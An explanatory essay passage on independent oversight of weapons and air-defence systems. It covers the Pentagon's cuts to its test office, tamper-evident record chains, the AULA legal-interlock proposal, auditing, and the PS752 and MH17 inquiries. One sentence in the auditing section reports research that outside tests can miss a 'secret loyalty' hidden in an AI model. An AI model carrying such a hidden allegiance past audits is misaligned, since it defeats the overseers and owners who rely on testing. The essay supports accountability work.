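The United States already has an office for testing weapons independently of the services that buy them. Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the defense secretary and Congress. It can't halt a programme that does badly, so it depends on publicity. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, former Pentagon acquisition head William LaPlante says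 that the press picks up the office's annual report and Congress then pays attention.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office's staff and ended its contractor support. His memo called some of its work redundant and put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviewed the results a year later. The civilian posts listed in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 before the order, 30 just after it and 45 by January 2026. Other accounts of the same review put the starting figure at 126. Posts covering space and strategic weapons fell from 14 to three, then rose to nine.

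The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that some programmes were cancelled or merged, so that part of the drop means little. In other cases, officials decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data because the Pentagon had stopped the work of the contractor that held it.

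Several officials linked the cuts at the Pentagon's testing office to Golden Dome, the missile shield. Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*, says the office put the shield on its oversight list at the end of April 2025. Days later, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked the office for a meeting, while Musk's company SpaceX was competing for work on the shield. One defence official believed the administration was worried about the problems independent testers might find. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump’s Pentagon* (Military Times, 2025) also cites multiple sources who said the shield was part of the reason for the cuts.

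The Pentagon's spokesman said that the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". But Defense Daily reports that Hegseth told a senator only that the concerns "were not specific to Golden Dome", so Golden Dome may have been among them. The sources who allege retaliation are anonymous, and the timing alone can't prove a motive. Even so, any future director will know that the defense secretary was able to cut the office by more than half within weeks of its decision to oversee the president's favourite weapon.

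Congress has pushed back with little visible effect. The defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. A statement accompanying that year's spending act called for a report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) found that the report still hadn't arrived in May.

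On 30 July 2026 the office's director, Amy Henninger, put 25 years of unclassified annual reports behind a login that requires a military identity card. The Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), lawmakers asked for the reports to be made public again. They pointed out that the law requires a version with no restrictions on distribution whenever the main report is secret.

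The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, but restricting the old reports does little to address it. Anyone could have copied them while they were public, and the watchdog group POGO (2026) has put an archive online. Withholding future reports would matter more, since publicity is the office's only real way to press a programme to fix its faults.

DefenseScoop reports that the Pentagon invited contractors and other vendors to watch the first Golden Dome tests. These companies may spot technical faults, but they hope to sell equipment to the system's owner, so they have little reason to complain if the system favours that owner.

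If a government wants its test office to keep operating after reporting bad results, the legislature should set the office's budget, list in law the systems it must test, and set an annual date for publishing its findings. In the United States, the president could probably still dismiss the director under the Supreme Court's ruling in Trump v. Slaughter, but a replacement would inherit the same duties and staff.

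### Records that nobody can quietly change

Once the system is running, inspectors depend on its records. Each decision's record should include the sensor data, the software version, the estimated probability, the engagement threshold, the protected list in force and the name of whoever approved the response. Nayak and colleagues include a scale for auditing in their scoring of human control over cyber weapons, and give full marks on that scale only if a body outside the unit that uses the weapon can review its logs.

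A tamper-evident record is one in which any later change can be detected. The usual method is to compute a fingerprint, a short string of characters that a standard mathematical function derives from the record's contents. Changing a single digit of the record produces a completely different fingerprint. Each new record also contains the previous record's fingerprint, so the records form a chain.

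Suppose record 500 shows that the system fired at an object with a 4 per cent chance of being hostile, and an officer later changes the 4 to 40. Record 500 would then no longer match the fingerprint stored in record 501. The officer could hide this by recalculating the fingerprints in record 501 and every later record. To prevent that, the system can send its latest fingerprint every few minutes to several bodies that the owner doesn't control, such as a court, an allied government and a legislative committee with members from every party. The fingerprint of a full record doesn't reveal what is in it, so even a rival state could hold a copy of the fingerprint.

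The chain can't show that a record was true when it was entered, and it can't preserve an event the system never recorded. If the system numbers its entries and adds a new entry every minute, even when nothing happens, gaps become visible. Radars and launchers can keep their own chains for comparison. Inspectors can also count the interceptors left in the battery, a crude check but hard to falsify.

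### Tying records to legal responsibility

In November 2026 Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, proposed a way to connect such records to the people who are legally responsible for an AI system. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) covers everything from payment software to autonomous weapons. It works in four steps:

1. The owner enters the system in a register that is independent of the companies and agencies that run AI. The entry names the person or organisation responsible for it.
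2. The owner writes the system's rules as ordinary legal text and pairs the precise ones with computer code. For a weapon, these would include the rules of engagement and the plan for each mission.
3. A separate component called the "legal interlock" checks each action against the rules before the system carries it out. The interlock can allow the action, deny it, send it to a person or pass it to a central server.
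4. The interlock records which system acted, which version of which rule applied, the verdict, the time and a fingerprint of the data. The owner may add an encrypted recording of the data itself, which only the people named in the rules can open. This part copies the way aviation law protects cockpit recordings.

After a mistaken shootdown, investigators could use these records to establish who approved the engagement, under which orders and on what data. They could also rerun the interlock on the same inputs to see whether it gave the same verdict. The AI model could lose its authority to act if someone changed it without authorisation. A machine-learning component could make a verdict stricter but never turn a refusal into permission.

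AULA would show whether a system followed its rules, but not whether those rules were neutral. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that code can't determine whether an attack would cause disproportionate harm to civilians, and that the rules don't limit anything their drafters forgot. The interlock might also produce false records or withhold real ones, so an owner would still want outsiders to hold fingerprints from the radars and launchers.

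Nobody has yet shown that the design works. Simulations comparing it with existing controls are still under way, and the delay that the interlock adds to each action is unpublished. That delay could rule it out for the fastest defences. The closest evidence comes from an earlier study, described by Blycha and colleagues, which tested ten language models from five companies with and without a fixed layer of rules around them. The gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates was 95.9 percentage points without the layer and 21.9 with it. This suggests that rules kept outside a model can keep behaviour fairly steady when an owner changes supplier, although answering questions is much easier to regulate than choosing which missile to intercept.

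### What auditors should look for

Auditors should visit at least once a year, and soon after any change to the protected list or the weight given to each mistake. They would confirm that the running software is the version that passed its tests, rerun the paired tests with new scenarios, and replay a sample of past decisions.

The 3/n rule applies to the sample too. If 300 decisions chosen at random all followed the rules, auditors can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 of the year's decisions broke them. That may be good enough for blocked network connections, but auditors should examine every interceptor launch. They should also examine the attacks that the system let through. In the dispute over Iron Dome and the Negev villages, residents complained about attacks that the system did not intercept, which a review of interceptor launches alone would have missed.

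A clean test result is weaker evidence of neutrality if the decision layer contains an AI model, because Lamerton and Roger found in May 2026 that outside tests of a model can miss a secret loyalty. Auditors therefore need the supplier's training records as well as access to the finished model, and the owner should secure both in the original contract.

### Iran's inquiry into Flight PS752

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defence battery shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Iran's forces were on alert because they had fired missiles at American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier. Officials blamed a technical fault for three days before admitting what had happened.

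Under international aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes leads the safety investigation. Iran's civil aviation authority therefore investigated a shootdown by Iran's own armed forces. Foreign experts attended when a French laboratory read the flight recorders in July 2020, six months after the crash. They had no comparable access to the missile battery, its crew or its commanders.

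The final report, in March 2021, attributed the shootdown to a series of errors. The crew hadn't realigned the battery after moving it, so its headings were wrong by 107 degrees and an airliner climbing away from the airport seemed to approach from another direction. The operator couldn't reach the command centre and fired without permission. This account is plausible, and it describes failures that good records would capture. But the report left the conduct of the armed forces to a separate military prosecution and didn't adequately explain why the airspace had stayed open during the alert.

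Ukraine's foreign minister called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true causes. A Canadian forensic team, working without access to the evidence in Iran, found no sign that the attack was planned, but accused Iran of blaming a few low-ranking people for senior officials' decisions. An Iranian military court convicted ten people in 2023, but foreign governments and many of the victims' families still dispute the official account.

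### The Dutch inquiry into Flight MH17

Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 broke up over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people, 196 of them Dutch. Ukraine had the right to lead the safety investigation but delegated it to the Netherlands within days.

The Dutch investigators had poor access to the crash site. Russian-backed separatists controlled the area, and the recovery of wreckage began only in November. Neither Ukraine nor Russia supplied raw data from the kind of radar that might have detected a missile. The investigators did receive the flight recorders, which the separatists had handed to Malaysian officials.

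In October 2015 the Dutch Safety Board concluded that a Buk surface-to-air missile had destroyed the aircraft, and traced the launch to an area of about 320 square kilometres. It also found that Ukraine had sufficient reason to close the airspace beforehand. Ukraine had delegated the inquiry to the board, so this criticism is good evidence that the board was independent.

The board didn't try to establish who fired the missile. A criminal investigation by the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine traced the launcher to a Russian army brigade, and in 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men in absentia of murder. The investigators stopped in 2023 without enough evidence to prosecute the launcher's crew.

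Russia rejected the findings. The missile's manufacturer argued that an older type of Buk had been fired from a different place, and Russian officials objected to Ukraine's role in the criminal investigation. That objection had some merit, since Ukraine also operated Buk missiles and was a party to the conflict. The Netherlands had a stake too, because it had lost so many citizens. But both investigations published much of their evidence, so critics could dispute particular fragments and flight paths, whereas critics of Iran's report could mostly object only to what it left out.

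Ukraine and Iran had different incentives, so the comparison supports delegation less than it first appears to. Ukraine believed that its enemies had shot down MH17, so it risked relatively little by letting outsiders investigate. Iran would have had to let foreigners question its own missile crews, which a government in its position is unlikely to accept in the days after a shootdown.

The owner should therefore commit to an outside investigation before the system enters service. It could sign an agreement that names an investigating body from another country and requires the owner to hand over sealed records within 48 hours, let investigators interview the crew, and allow the findings to be published. Partners in a joint command could require each other to sign. An owner could still break the agreement after a disaster, but its refusal would be public and easy to understand.

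### Keeping secrets without escaping scrutiny

Some information inspectors need, such as the engagement threshold and the protected list, is dangerous to publish. But secrecy also protects the owner from embarrassment, and outsiders can't easily tell which purpose a particular secret serves.

The simplest compromise is to write two versions of each report. DOT&E did this for the 2025 missile defence tests, writing a short unclassified summary of what the systems had achieved and a classified assessment. Readers of the summary could learn, for instance, that the Aegis system on Guam had intercepted a medium-range missile. Since July 2026, the restrictions on the office's website have also covered the unclassified version.

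Inspectors with security clearance can examine the settings directly, but the owner's government usually grants the clearances and can withdraw them. Nayak and colleagues suggest that the panel reviewing an autonomous cyber weapon should include at least one independent expert on AI governance and a specialist in the law of war. The panel would deposit its findings with the Red Cross within 90 days of the weapon being ready for use. For an air defence system, the legislature could choose the independent members and let a court hear appeals if the government refused them clearance.

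Legislative committees have more authority than inspectors because they control money. They can hold closed hearings, read classified reports and refuse to pay for a system whose owner won't cooperate. Governments can still obstruct them. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee sent a report on Russia to the prime minister in October 2019, but it wasn't published until July 2020, after a general election. In the United States, War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* argues that Congress can't legally force a disobedient administration to follow its requirements and has to rely on funding, oversight and impeachment. A majority loyal to the president may not want to use any of these. Committee rules should therefore let the minority party demand records and commission an audit on its own.

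Fingerprints can also stop the owner from rewriting a protected list undetected, even if the list stays secret for years. When officials sign a new list, they can add a long random number to it and publish the fingerprint of the result. The random number stops anyone from working out the list by guessing possible versions and comparing fingerprints. If investigators later need to know whether a town was on the list before an attack, the owner must produce a list and a number that match the published fingerprint.
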